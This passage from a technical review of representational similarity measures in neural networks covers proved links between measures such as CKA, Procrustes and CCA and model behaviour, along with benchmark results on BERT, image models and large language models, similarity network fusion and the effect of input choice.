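Stitching lies between these two notions, because it keeps one model's own readout and fits only a connecting map. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, derived a bound on the resulting loss. Let A be the mean squared error that remains when a linear map predicts Y from X as well as possible, and let R be the second model's own squared loss. Suppose the layers after Y can magnify a difference in activations by at most a factor κ. Then

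$$R_{\text{stitched}}\ \le\ \big(\sqrt{R}+\kappa\sqrt{A}\big)^2$$

If R is 0.04 and A is 0.01, the stitched loss is at most 0.09 when κ = 1 but could reach 1.44 when κ = 10. Deep networks can have a large κ, so a close fit between early layers may guarantee little about the output.

The paper presents this as a bound by kernel alignment, but A is a regression error, so a CKA score cannot replace it in the formula. The mean squared Procrustes error can, because a rotation is one of the linear maps the regression can choose from. This error is therefore never smaller than A and gives a valid, if looser, bound.

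The formula is uninformative if only a linear output layer follows Y. Insulla and colleagues show that the connecting map and the output layer then act together as one linear readout of X. The stitched loss therefore measures how well X supports the task, regardless of Y.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

CKA has its own link to readouts, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out. Take a target t that assigns a number to each of the N inputs. A linear readout of X has weights w and gives the values Xw. Choose the weights that maximise

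$$\frac1N\,t^{\top}Xw-\frac12\,w^{\top}Gw$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises the readout by an amount that depends on the matrix G. The solution is w = G⁻¹Xᵀt/N. We obtain weights v for Y in the same way and measure the agreement between the two readouts by the inner product of Xw and Yv.

Now average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next and have equal variance. After normalisation, the average agreement is exactly a familiar measure:

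- Linear CKA, if G is a multiple of the identity, which penalises only large weights.
- Mean squared CCA, if G is the covariance of the activations and the layers have equal width. This gives ordinary least-squares readouts.

Mixing the two penalties gives ridge regression, a standard method for noisy data. The average squared difference between the ridge readouts is another published measure, called GULP.

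This gives CKA a behavioural meaning, but a narrow one. The readout behind CKA weights each direction by its variance instead of minimising prediction error, so strong directions dominate the score. In the earlier example with 101 directions, once we set Y's weak directions to zero, a target that follows one of them can be read from X but not from Y at all. The average agreement is still 0.995, because the strong direction supplies about 99% of the squared signal in X's readout of a random target.

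The targets are also unlike real tasks, because two almost identical photographs of one dog get unrelated values, whereas any sensible task would treat them alike. The formula can be extended to other distributions of targets by adding a table of how similar the targets are for each pair of inputs. Harvey and colleagues also suggest fixing the target in advance when a study concerns a particular task. They express the best and worst agreement over all targets as eigenvalues of a matrix.

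For Procrustes they proved bounds instead of an equality. Scale both layers to Frobenius norm 1, let d be the Procrustes distance, and let g be the average squared gap between the readouts that correspond to CKA. Then

$$\frac{d^4}{R_\Delta}\ \le\ g\ \le\ \frac{4d^2-d^4}{R_\Delta}$$

where R_Δ, which is at least 2, is an effective number of dimensions of the difference between the two tables of inner products. A distance of 0.1 therefore limits g to about 0.02. The reverse is weaker. If g is 0.01, then d² is at most 0.14 when R_Δ is 2, but it could be as high as 1 when R_Δ is 100, and its maximum is 2. So a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, while similar readouts guarantee a small distance only when the two tables differ in few dimensions. This agrees with what Cloos and colleagues observed when they optimised both scores at once.

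### Same readouts, different units

Two layers may support the same readouts even if their responses are organised differently across units. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) calls similarity in readouts decoding alignment and similarity in how responses are organised across units encoding alignment. Decoding concerns the rows of X, where each input is a point, while encoding concerns the columns, where each unit is a point and units with similar responses lie close together.

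One experiment compared 40 small convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Twenty were trained normally, and the other 20 were trained with an added penalty that pulled units with the same preferred digit towards the same response pattern. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. The table shows how well each group matched the normal networks.

| Measure | Normal networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
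| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit arrangement | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the first three differences was statistically significant, but the last measure clearly separated the groups. It uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two clouds of units without requiring the units to be matched in advance.

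Units in the clustered networks also responded more selectively to single digits, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected to one another. On heavily blurred digits, the clustered networks were 28.2% accurate, compared with 31.8% for the normal networks.

This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the arrangement of units directly. However, the difference in behaviour is small, and the penalty may have affected robustness other than through clustering. Measures that ignore rotation predictably miss the arrangement of units. Soft matching, which pairs individual units, or an index of lifetime sparseness might also have detected the difference, but the study did not compare them. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their measure identifies causal circuits, and regard it as an addition to CKA and RSA.

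*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how far two models share a mechanistic interpretation. The bounds are based on how well linear regression maps one model's representation to the other's. The paper acknowledges a tension between the richness of representations and a measure that allows only linear maps.

### Proved links, measure by measure

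| Measure | What is proved about behaviour | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | At a score of 1, every linear readout of one layer has an exact counterpart on the other | Equal widths, full rank |
| CCA, last layer | Identical output probabilities imply a score of 1 | Diversity condition; nearly identical probabilities are not enough |
| Linear CKA | The score is the average agreement between linear readouts | Penalty on weights only; random, uncorrelated targets |
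| Procrustes | A small distance limits the average gap between readouts, and the loss when one model's layer feeds the other's readout | Normalised layers for the first; known κ and the best rotation for the second |
| Linear regression | A small error limits the loss after stitching | Known κ |
| RSA on inner products | Networks with the same function have the same table | Smallest weights or activations; without this, wide ReLU networks can reach almost any score on few inputs |
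| Neighbour ranks | Better generalisation need not bring closer alignment | Two-layer linear networks trained on noisy data |

The last row rests on the formula by Umar and Laio in the previous section.

The guarantees for CCA, CKA and Procrustes hold only on the inputs in X. When there are more units than inputs, CCA can be 1 even for unrelated layers. Every readout from one layer then has an exact counterpart in the other on those inputs, but the two may give different outputs on a new input.

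Activation sparsity and two-dimensional plots have no comparable guarantee, and simple constructions show that neither can determine behaviour alone. Adding units with outgoing weights of zero leaves every output unchanged. Mostly silent units make the layer look sparser, while strongly varying ones can dominate the first two principal components and change the PCA plot.

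## Which measures track behaviour when they are tested?

The proofs in the previous section rest on conditions that trained networks seldom meet exactly. Researchers can instead measure how differently trained networks behave and check whether a similarity measure ranks them accordingly. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to decide the right ranking. Grounding by prediction uses the models' outputs, so two models that predict differently should get a low similarity score. Grounding by design uses how the models were trained. Researchers train groups of models under different conditions, for example with correct or random labels, and expect two models from the same group to score higher than two from different groups.

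### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues introduced grounding by prediction in 2021, after CKA and PWCCA had given conflicting results about which layers of different networks were most similar. Borrowing two terms from statistical testing, they called a measure sensitive if it responds to changes that affect behaviour, and specific if it ignores changes that do not.

The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models, each with 12 layers of 768 units, that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. Layer 7 of one model should therefore be close to layer 7 of the other. PWCCA instead put the two layers further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes was in between, separating the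 effect of a different layer from that of a different seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

To check sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. They trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. A deletion counted as detectable by a measure once the measured change in the representation was larger than the change from a new random seed. The table shows the results for the last layer, where the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion and guessing would give 50%.

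| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and by then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. We would expect this weakness from the example with 101 directions. PWCCA detected the deletion earliest, even though its strong reaction to a new seed raises its detection threshold.

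### From thresholds to rank correlations

A new seed does sometimes change what a network does, so a measure that reacts to seeds isn't necessarily wrong. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the two checks with a general procedure. Let S be a set of representations and f a measure of behaviour, such as probe accuracy. Take the representation A with the highest f as a reference, and compute

$$\mathrm{rank\ correlation}\big(d(A,B),\ |f(A)-f(B)|\big)\quad\text{over all }B\text{ in }S$$

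The result is 1 if the distances from A rise in the same order as the gaps in behaviour, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The reference is the best model because poor models can fail in different ways, so two of them may be far apart even though their accuracy is the same.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image models because they had fewer inputs than units.

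| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
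| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes has a good reputation partly because of this study, but it came first on only one of the six language tests. Its advantage was consistency, since it never came last, while CKA fell behind on the tests of deleted components and PWCCA on the tests of layers. The averages over the language tests were close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

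The test with misleading word overlap used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words without one sentence implying the other. All three measures partly reflected this difference, even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences. Comparing representations can therefore reveal differences in robustness without the inputs that expose them.

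That result did not carry over to the tests on antonyms, numbers and corrupted images, which Ding and colleagues offered as a challenge set for future measures. The models in these tests differed in every training seed, including the one for pretraining. Accuracy varied less than on the word-overlap test, so there was less to detect, and the pretraining seed may have added differences in representation unrelated to accuracy.

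Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, made some progress on the language part of this set by comparing several layers at once. They convert each layer's table of inner products into the transition probabilities of a random walk among the inputs. They then multiply the matrices of several layers together and apply CKA to the products. This measure, AD-CKA, reached 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numbers, still a weak link. (The paper's table swaps the labels of its two correlation coefficients, as a comparison with Ding and colleagues' values shows. These are the Spearman figures.)

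### Six tests for 24 measures

The ReSi benchmark extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations. It has two tests grounded by prediction and four grounded by design.

| Test | Models or layers compared | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Ten models that differ only in seed | Give lower similarity where accuracy differs more |
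| Output gap | The same models | Give lower similarity where predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Separate the groups |
| Shortcuts | Groups trained with an added feature that reveals the label more or less often | Separate the groups |
| Augmentation | Groups trained on inputs altered to different degrees | Separate the groups |
| Layer order | Layers of one model | Give higher similarity to layers that are closer together |

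For the three tests with groups, Klabunde and colleagues sort all pairs of models by similarity and check whether pairs from the same group come first. Their score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all same-group pairs come before the others. With five groups of five models, 50 of the 300 pairs come from the same group, so a random order would score about 0.17. The other tests use rank correlations.

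No measure did well everywhere. Linear CKA had the best overall rank in language but came eighth in vision and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, a variant of neighbourhood overlap, was the best in vision, and other measures of neighbours did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

The next table shows how much one measure can vary even on a single model and dataset, BERT on film reviews. The last two measures compare descriptive statistics, concentricity and uniformity. Concentricity is the average cosine similarity between the inputs' vectors and their mean. Uniformity describes how evenly the vectors spread out.

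| Measure | Accuracy gap | Output gap | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, norms set to 1 | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, original sizes | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
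| Concentricity difference | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Uniformity difference | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly, but on both prediction tests it tended to rate models as more alike when their predictions differed more. CKA had the best overall rank in language, but it did not come first among the 24 measures on any of the six tests in this example.

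Concentricity separated the groups with random labels almost perfectly but did not help predict differences in output. A single number per representation can evidently capture one effect of training very well. Such results may not transfer to other architectures. On layer order, concentricity scored 0.96 in BERT but −0.78 in ResNet18, an image classifier. Another descriptive statistic, the length of the mean vector, separated ResNet18's random-label groups perfectly, but its correlation with differences in that network's output was −0.38.

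The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the activations are normalised. Keeping their original sizes raised the score for random labels from 0.49 to 0.86, which suggests that memorising random labels changes the overall size of BERT's activations. For GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, keeping the original sizes lowered the correlation with output differences from 0.63 to −0.18. Normalisation can therefore matter more than the choice between Procrustes and CKA. Replacing the normalised Procrustes distance with its angular version makes no difference here, because both put pairs of models in the same order.

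Khandait and Gerken report the same accuracy test for SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that is newer than BERT. The correlation was 0.46 for normalised Procrustes and 0.48 for CKA, compared with −0.14 and −0.06 for BERT. AD-CKA had the highest correlation for both models, at 0.58 for SmolLM2 and 0.43 for BERT, but for ResNet18 it reached only 0.17, against 0.36 for ordinary CKA. The best choice of layers for AD-CKA also depended on the test, while measures restricted to the last layer have no such choice.

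### Comparing image models of different designs

Models that differ only in random seed are a narrow sample. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 image models, including convolutional networks, transformers and networks with random weights. It used up to nine similarity measures and ten measures of behaviour on 20 datasets. Some datasets showed familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as silhouettes, and others were for new tasks, such as recognising flowers.

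To measure behaviour, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and compared the readouts' predictions on new images. Some behavioural measures compared the predicted probabilities, some compared which classes the models confused, and others compared which individual images they got right. For each dataset, they scored how similarly each pair of models behaved and how similar their representations were, then correlated the two sets of scores.

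The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. Linear regression did poorly probably because it is too flexible. A trained network's activations can predict those of an untrained one well, although the two behave quite differently.

These correlations may depend heavily on the untrained networks. Bo and colleagues measured how well each method separated groups of models using d′, the difference between average within-group and between-group scores in standard deviations. Every behavioural measure separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none separated convolutional networks from transformers with a d′ above 0.61. A measure that only detected training would therefore correlate well with behaviour in this collection of models. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models best,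 with a d′ of 3.73, while CCA and linear regression had a d′ of about 0.6. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested coarse distinctions and leave finer ones to future work.

CCA came last here, whereas PWCCA led on the fine-tuned copies of BERT. These results may be compatible. The BERT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so a change in a weak direction probably came from fine-tuning. Weak directions can differ between a convolutional network and a transformer for many reasons unrelated to behaviour.

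The readouts in this study were new, so the results concern what a later stage could extract from a layer, not what each network does with its own readout. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) tested the two separately by ablating units. All the similarity measures tracked changes in what a linear probe could decode more closely than changes in the network's own performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) similarly reports that stitched networks can perform well at quite different CKA values.

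### Tests on large language models

The largest of the newer studies, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), examines how two models interact. Potter, Eisape and colleagues had 23 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters play eight games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. They computed CKA on texts from outside the games, such as 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and averaged it over all pairs of layers.

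Four of the games rewarded cooperation. In one, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. In another, both could pay into a shared pot that grew by 30% and was then split equally. In the third, each model demanded part of a dollar, and both got nothing if their demands totalled more than a dollar. In the fourth, each tried to name two thirds of the average of their two numbers. As CKA rises from 0 to 1, the fitted model predicts 88% more correct guesses, 35% more money from the shared pot, 30% more from the divided dollar and a 4.5% higher score in the number game. The observed CKA values ran from 0.11 to 0.92, so the real differences were somewhat smaller.

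The other four games were creative tasks in which two models brainstormed together and then wrote separately. Pairs with higher CKA produced fewer distinct answers, and the effect was largest for haiku. Answer quality showed no consistent trend.

Potter and colleagues tested several other explanations for the link. It remained when they controlled for each model's general tendencies and for the gap between the two models on a standard knowledge test. It also remained when they controlled for identical models, shared families, shared tokenizers (the software that splits text into units) and differences in size. Debiased CKA gave consistent results, so the effect of layer width on ordinary CKA cannot explain the trend. In the number game, however, the link was no longer significant once they controlled for how close the two models' choices were.

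This is good evidence that CKA can predict something useful about models before anyone pairs them. It doesn't show that similar representations cause cooperation, because overlapping training data might both give two models similar activations and help them understand each other's hints. It also doesn't show that CKA predicts better than other measures, since Potter and colleagues tested no others. The outcome also differs from behavioural similarity, because two selfish models can behave identically and still earn little from the shared pot.

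*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examines how each of 17 language models responds to 20 kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In models where the change in CKA reached deeper into the network, the wording of the answers also varied more (rank correlation 0.76, or 0.65 without prompts that dictate a format). CKA and Procrustes had a correlation of 0.99, so either would have led to the same conclusion. But the two measures can differ widely when a change shrinks weak directions.

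Other evidence is weaker. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) uses CKA to compare the original Llama-3-8B with versions that were trained further. The scores had absolute rank correlations of only 0.38 with training loss and 0.35 with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts new text.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested how similarity measures respond to changes in meaning. They compared 16 language models on ordinary sentences, then altered the sentences for only one model in each pair. Scrambling the words lowered RSA from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44. Changes in logic, such as replacing "nobody" with "a person", lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But exchanging the roles in "The president advised the doctor" hardly affected the score. The effects had the same order of size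 under Procrustes and linear regression, which were fitted on the original sentences and then applied to the altered ones.

A high score on such sentences is therefore poor evidence that two models agree about who advised whom. Wu and Khosla did not compare the scores with the models' answers, so their results do not show whether the models ignore the difference. Information about roles may lie in weak directions that a readout can still use.

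### Why a good test result may not transfer

The tests with different seeds remove many confounding factors, but they leave little variation to detect. If ten models have nearly the same accuracy, the order of the gaps between them may be mostly chance. Ten models also form only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In Bo and colleagues' collection, by contrast, the largest differences are so obvious that a crude measure can find them.

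Most of ReSi's tests use only the last hidden layer, so its results may not apply to other layers. In the language models that Khandait and Gerken studied, combining layers from across the network best predicted gaps in accuracy, while the deepest layers best predicted differences in output. In the games, the first third of the layers was most strongly linked to both cooperation and novelty, which Potter and colleagues attribute to a shared grounding in word meaning.

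The test also uses the chosen behaviour as a proxy for everything else a model does. Two classifiers can both be 90% accurate even if exactly one of them is right on as many as 20% of the inputs. A measure that detected this difference would score worse on a test based on accuracy gaps. Comparing individual predictions avoids that problem, but only for the inputs in the test set. Ding and colleagues note that they considered only a handful of behaviours and suggest others, such as modularity.

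Each kind of grounding has a weakness. When predictions are the test, a difference in them may come from the readout instead of the representation, as when the output weights change sign and the hidden layer stays the same. Using groups of models assumes that a difference in training produces a corresponding difference in the representation. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their models behaved as intended, but two models can behave identically and still work differently inside. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), which rates measures by how well they separate families of models, acknowledges that the expected grouping is based on human intuition.

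Almost all of these tests also use only the order of the scores or how they vary together. They can show that one measure ranks pairs of models better than another, but not whether a CKA of 0.8 is high enough to treat two models as interchangeable.

### Procrustes, sparsity and projection

Researchers have thoroughly tested only one of the three measures this report covers in detail, Procrustes. It did consistently well on BERT, correlated best with behaviour among the 19 image models and ranked in the top half of ReSi's measures. But it failed on the challenge set and on accuracy gaps between BERT models.

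None of these benchmarks includes an index of activation sparsity. The descriptive statistics in ReSi are the closest substitute because they also assign a number to each representation separately, but unlike sparsity, concentricity, uniformity and the length of the mean vector stay the same when the activations are rotated. Some of the tested measures do depend on the axes. One of them, soft matching, was the best at separating convolutional networks from transformers in Bo and colleagues' study, but behaviour hardly differed between those two groups, so this result provides little evidence about function.

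Testing sparsity would be easy, because the difference between two layers' Gini indices can replace d in Ding and colleagues' procedure. The choice of behaviour would matter, since a sparsity index seems more likely to predict how well a model works after units are removed than how accurate the intact model is.

Two-dimensional pictures of representations are harder to test because they do not produce a score. Khandait and Gerken note that work using diffusion methods to visualise hidden layers has not yielded a similarity measure between networks. A benchmark could score the mismatch between two aligned pictures, or ask people to judge from pictures which models behave alike, but none of these benchmarks does either. The benchmarks do test neighbourhood measures computed on the full activations, which can help readers check an impression from a picture. Jaccard similarity, one of these measures,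 did well in vision, which supports using it as a check but does not show that the pictures are reliable.

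## Does using several measures improve conclusions?

The benchmarks in the previous section scored each measure separately. Using several measures makes sense only if the second or third adds something that the first missed. The most direct test so far compares how well a combination of measures and each single measure sort models into known groups.

### Sorting 35 vision models into families

Wu, Saha and colleagues compared 35 image models, all trained on ImageNet, in *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) and, at greater length, in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2026). The models fell into six families based on their architecture and whether they were trained with labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). A good measure should give higher scores to two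 models from the same family than to two from different families. The table shows d′, the gap between the average same-family and different-family scores, in standard deviations.

| Measure | d′ between model families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |
| All seven, fused | 12.42 |

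Measures that fit one representation to another separated families less well as the maps they allowed became more flexible, from matching units to rotation to any linear map. Wu and colleagues suggest that different families may share much of the information a linear readout can use but arrange it differently.

They repeated the test on brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Here a good measure should match a visual region in one person with the same region in another. The fused score reached a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. Simply averaging the rescaled scores did not produce a comparable gain in either test.

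### How the fusion works

Similarity Network Fusion is a method from biology, where researchers use it to combine several kinds of molecular data. It starts with a table for each measure, with a score for every pair of models.

1. Average the two directions of each score and subtract the result from 1. This gives a dissimilarity Q_ij between models i and j.
2. Turn each dissimilarity into an affinity that falls off quickly with distance:

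$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_{ij}}\exp\left(-\frac{Q_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_{ij}^2}\right),\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\frac12\cdot\frac{\bar Q_i+\bar Q_j+Q_{ij}}{3}$$

   Here Q̄_i is the average dissimilarity between model i and its five nearest neighbours.

3. Rescale each row to sum to 1 and make the table symmetric again. Call the result P. Make a second table, M, that keeps only each model's five nearest neighbours, with rows that also sum to 1.
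4. Update every measure's table from the tables of the other measures, 20 times over:

$$P^{(v)}\leftarrow M^{(v)}\,\Big(\text{average of }P^{(u)}\text{ over }u\ne v\Big)\,M^{(v)\top}+I$$

5. Average the final tables over all measures, then rescale the rows and make the result symmetric.

Step 4 replaces the affinity between two models under one measure with a weighted average of their neighbours' affinities under the other measures. This strengthens links that appear under several measures, while weak links that appear under only one tend to fade.

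### How much of the gain comes from combining measures?

The increase from 3.95 to 12.42 probably overstates the benefit of combining measures, because the procedure sharpens groups by itself. Suppose each model has a similarity of 0.8 to models in its family and 0.6 to other models, and its five nearest neighbours are all in its family. Step 2 turns these similarities into affinities of 0.54 and 0.033, which raises the ratio between them from 1.3 to 16.

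Step 4 has a similar effect. Each round adds 1 to every model's affinity with itself, and the next round spreads that increase among models with common neighbours. In a family of six equally similar models whose nearest neighbours are one another, 20 rounds add about 3.2 to every affinity within the family and nothing to affinities with other families. This would happen even if all seven tables were copies of one measure.

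The effect was probably weaker in the actual study, because four of the six families had only four members, so each member's list of five neighbours had to include members of other families. Running the same 20 rounds on copies of RSA would show how much of the gain comes from having different measures. The published baselines are the unprocessed single measures and their plain average.

It would also help to compare the measures using a statistic that doesn't change when a measure's scale is stretched. *Measuring the Measures*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports how often a same-family pair scored higher than a different-family pair, which is one such statistic. This happened 93% of the time for RSA, 90% for both soft matching and Procrustes, and 81% for linear regression. By this statistic, soft matching has almost no lead over Procrustes, and perfect separation would improve on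 RSA by only seven percentage points.

The fused table suggested a grouping that was not built into the family labels, with self-supervised models clustering together whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. But the clusters of self-supervised models changed on CIFAR-10 images. Wu and colleagues caution that fusion gives a global summary and that the individual measures are still needed to show which property makes two models similar.

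Sorting models into families is also a different task from predicting their behaviour, because models from different families may behave very similarly, as convolutional networks and transformers did in Bo and colleagues' study.

### A property that similarity scores miss

A stronger reason to add a measure is that it responds to something the others ignore by design. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, proposes a measure of how well any half of a layer's units reproduces the layer's geometry. The method splits the units at random into halves A and B, computes a table of cosine distances between inputs for each half, and correlates the ranks of the two tables:

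$$\mathrm{stability}(X)=\mathbb{E}_{A,B}\Big[\mathrm{Spearman}\big(\mathrm{vec}(S_A),\ \mathrm{vec}(S_B)\big)\Big]$$

Raju averages stability over 30 random splits of the units. A value near 1 means the units are redundant, in that either half shows the same inputs as similar. Like sparsity, stability describes one representation at a time and depends on the axes. Rotating one synthetic representation onto its principal components lowered its stability from 0.903 to nearly 0, while its CKA with the original stayed at exactly 1.

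How strongly stability correlates with CKA depends on what varies. Across 237 combinations of ordinary encoders and data, the rank correlation was 0.33. It rose to 0.75 when Raju altered representations by adding noise, dropping units or applying random projections, and fell to −0.47 when he reduced them to a limited number of principal components. He does not interpret a correlation pooled across all cases, because it would depend on how many of each kind were included.

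Training can also change CKA and stability separately. Raju trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of a method that favours solutions robust to small changes in the weights. Accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.6%. As the strength increased, CKA with the ordinary networks fell steadily to 0.925, while stability rose from 0.806 to 0.872 and then fell to 0.851.

Stability has a limited connection to behaviour. For 170 vision models, Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of the units and recorded how much their accuracy varied. On its own, stability was associated with steadier probes on some datasets and less steady ones on another. After Raju controlled for an estimate of how well the full layer suits the task, higher stability was associated with steadier probes on five of six datasets, with partial correlations between −0.32 and −0.51. That estimate predicted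 probe steadiness more consistently than stability did. On a dataset of flowers, DINOv2, a self-supervised model family, had the lowest stability of 36 families but the steadiest probes. Stability had no consistent link to accuracy on corrupted images.

### Redundant measures

Adding a measure may also add nothing. Wu and colleagues cite a proof by Williams that RSA and linear CKA are equivalent with suitable centring, which explains their nearly equal d′. Let K = XXᵀ be the table of inner products. The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs is

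$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$$

Subtracting the row and column means, which we can write as multiplying by a centring matrix H on both sides, removes the first two terms. This leaves

$$-\tfrac12\,HDH=HKH$$

Centring the table of squared distances therefore gives the centred table of inner products, apart from a constant factor. If RSA compares the centred tables of squared distances by cosine similarity, its score equals linear CKA. The usual form of RSA uses correlation distances and doesn't centre the table, so its score can differ from linear CKA.

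Averaging measures removes less error when their errors are correlated. If the errors of m measures have equal variance and correlate at r, the error variance of their average is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m times that of a single measure. Averaging three measures would remove two thirds of the error variance if their errors were independent, but only 7% if they correlated at 0.9. Redundant measures also carry extra weight as a group in an average or a fusion. In the study of 35 models, three of the seven measures (RSA, CKA and soft matching) agreed closely with one another.

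Measures that differ in what they ignore are therefore a better choice, because the gap between their scores indicates how the representations differ. The section on Procrustes compared reordering with rotation, and rotation and linear regression are another such pair. If linear regression predicts each representation well from the other but rotation does not align them well, the two representations stretch their directions differently.

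### When the inputs matter more than the measure

No measure can correct a poor choice of inputs, because the inputs define the rows of X and Y before any measure is applied. Khaous and Wisniewski, in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels to test how much the choice of inputs matters. Phoneticians can place each vowel in a plane according to the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which they compute from the recording. This gives a table of distances between vowels that does not depend on the models being compared. A representation scores high if its own table of distances agrees with this one.

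One study compared 27 representations in 15 languages, including trained speech models, untrained networks and simple features computed from the sound spectrum. For one trained model and one set of spectral features, the researchers then varied which English vowels they included, drawing 500 random sets of vowels of each size.

| Vowels compared | Average gap between the two | Standard deviation across sets |
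|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

With five vowels, the average gap was 0.0545, but two random sets gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Two researchers using different sets could therefore disagree, one finding a clear advantage for the trained model and the other a clear disadvantage. Restricting the sets to those as widely spread as real vowel systems reduced the standard deviation only to 0.113. Using larger sets hardly changed the average gap but made the results vary much less. With 12 or more vowels, the standard deviation was smaller than the average gap.

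Much of the agreement between the RSA, CKA and Procrustes rankings came from the easy distinction between trained and untrained networks. Across all 27 representations, their rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.97, but among the 16 trained and spectral representations, they fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

In the English results, rankings of those 16 representations by RSA and Procrustes had a rank correlation of 0.64. Rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.84, and those from two sets of five only 0.31. The choice of vowels therefore affected the ranking more than the choice of measure did when there were five vowels, but less when there were 14. The paper's title is too strong for larger sets, at least for rankings.

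Grouping inputs into broad categories can also hide a poor model's weaknesses. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average, while the six strongest gained only 0.03.

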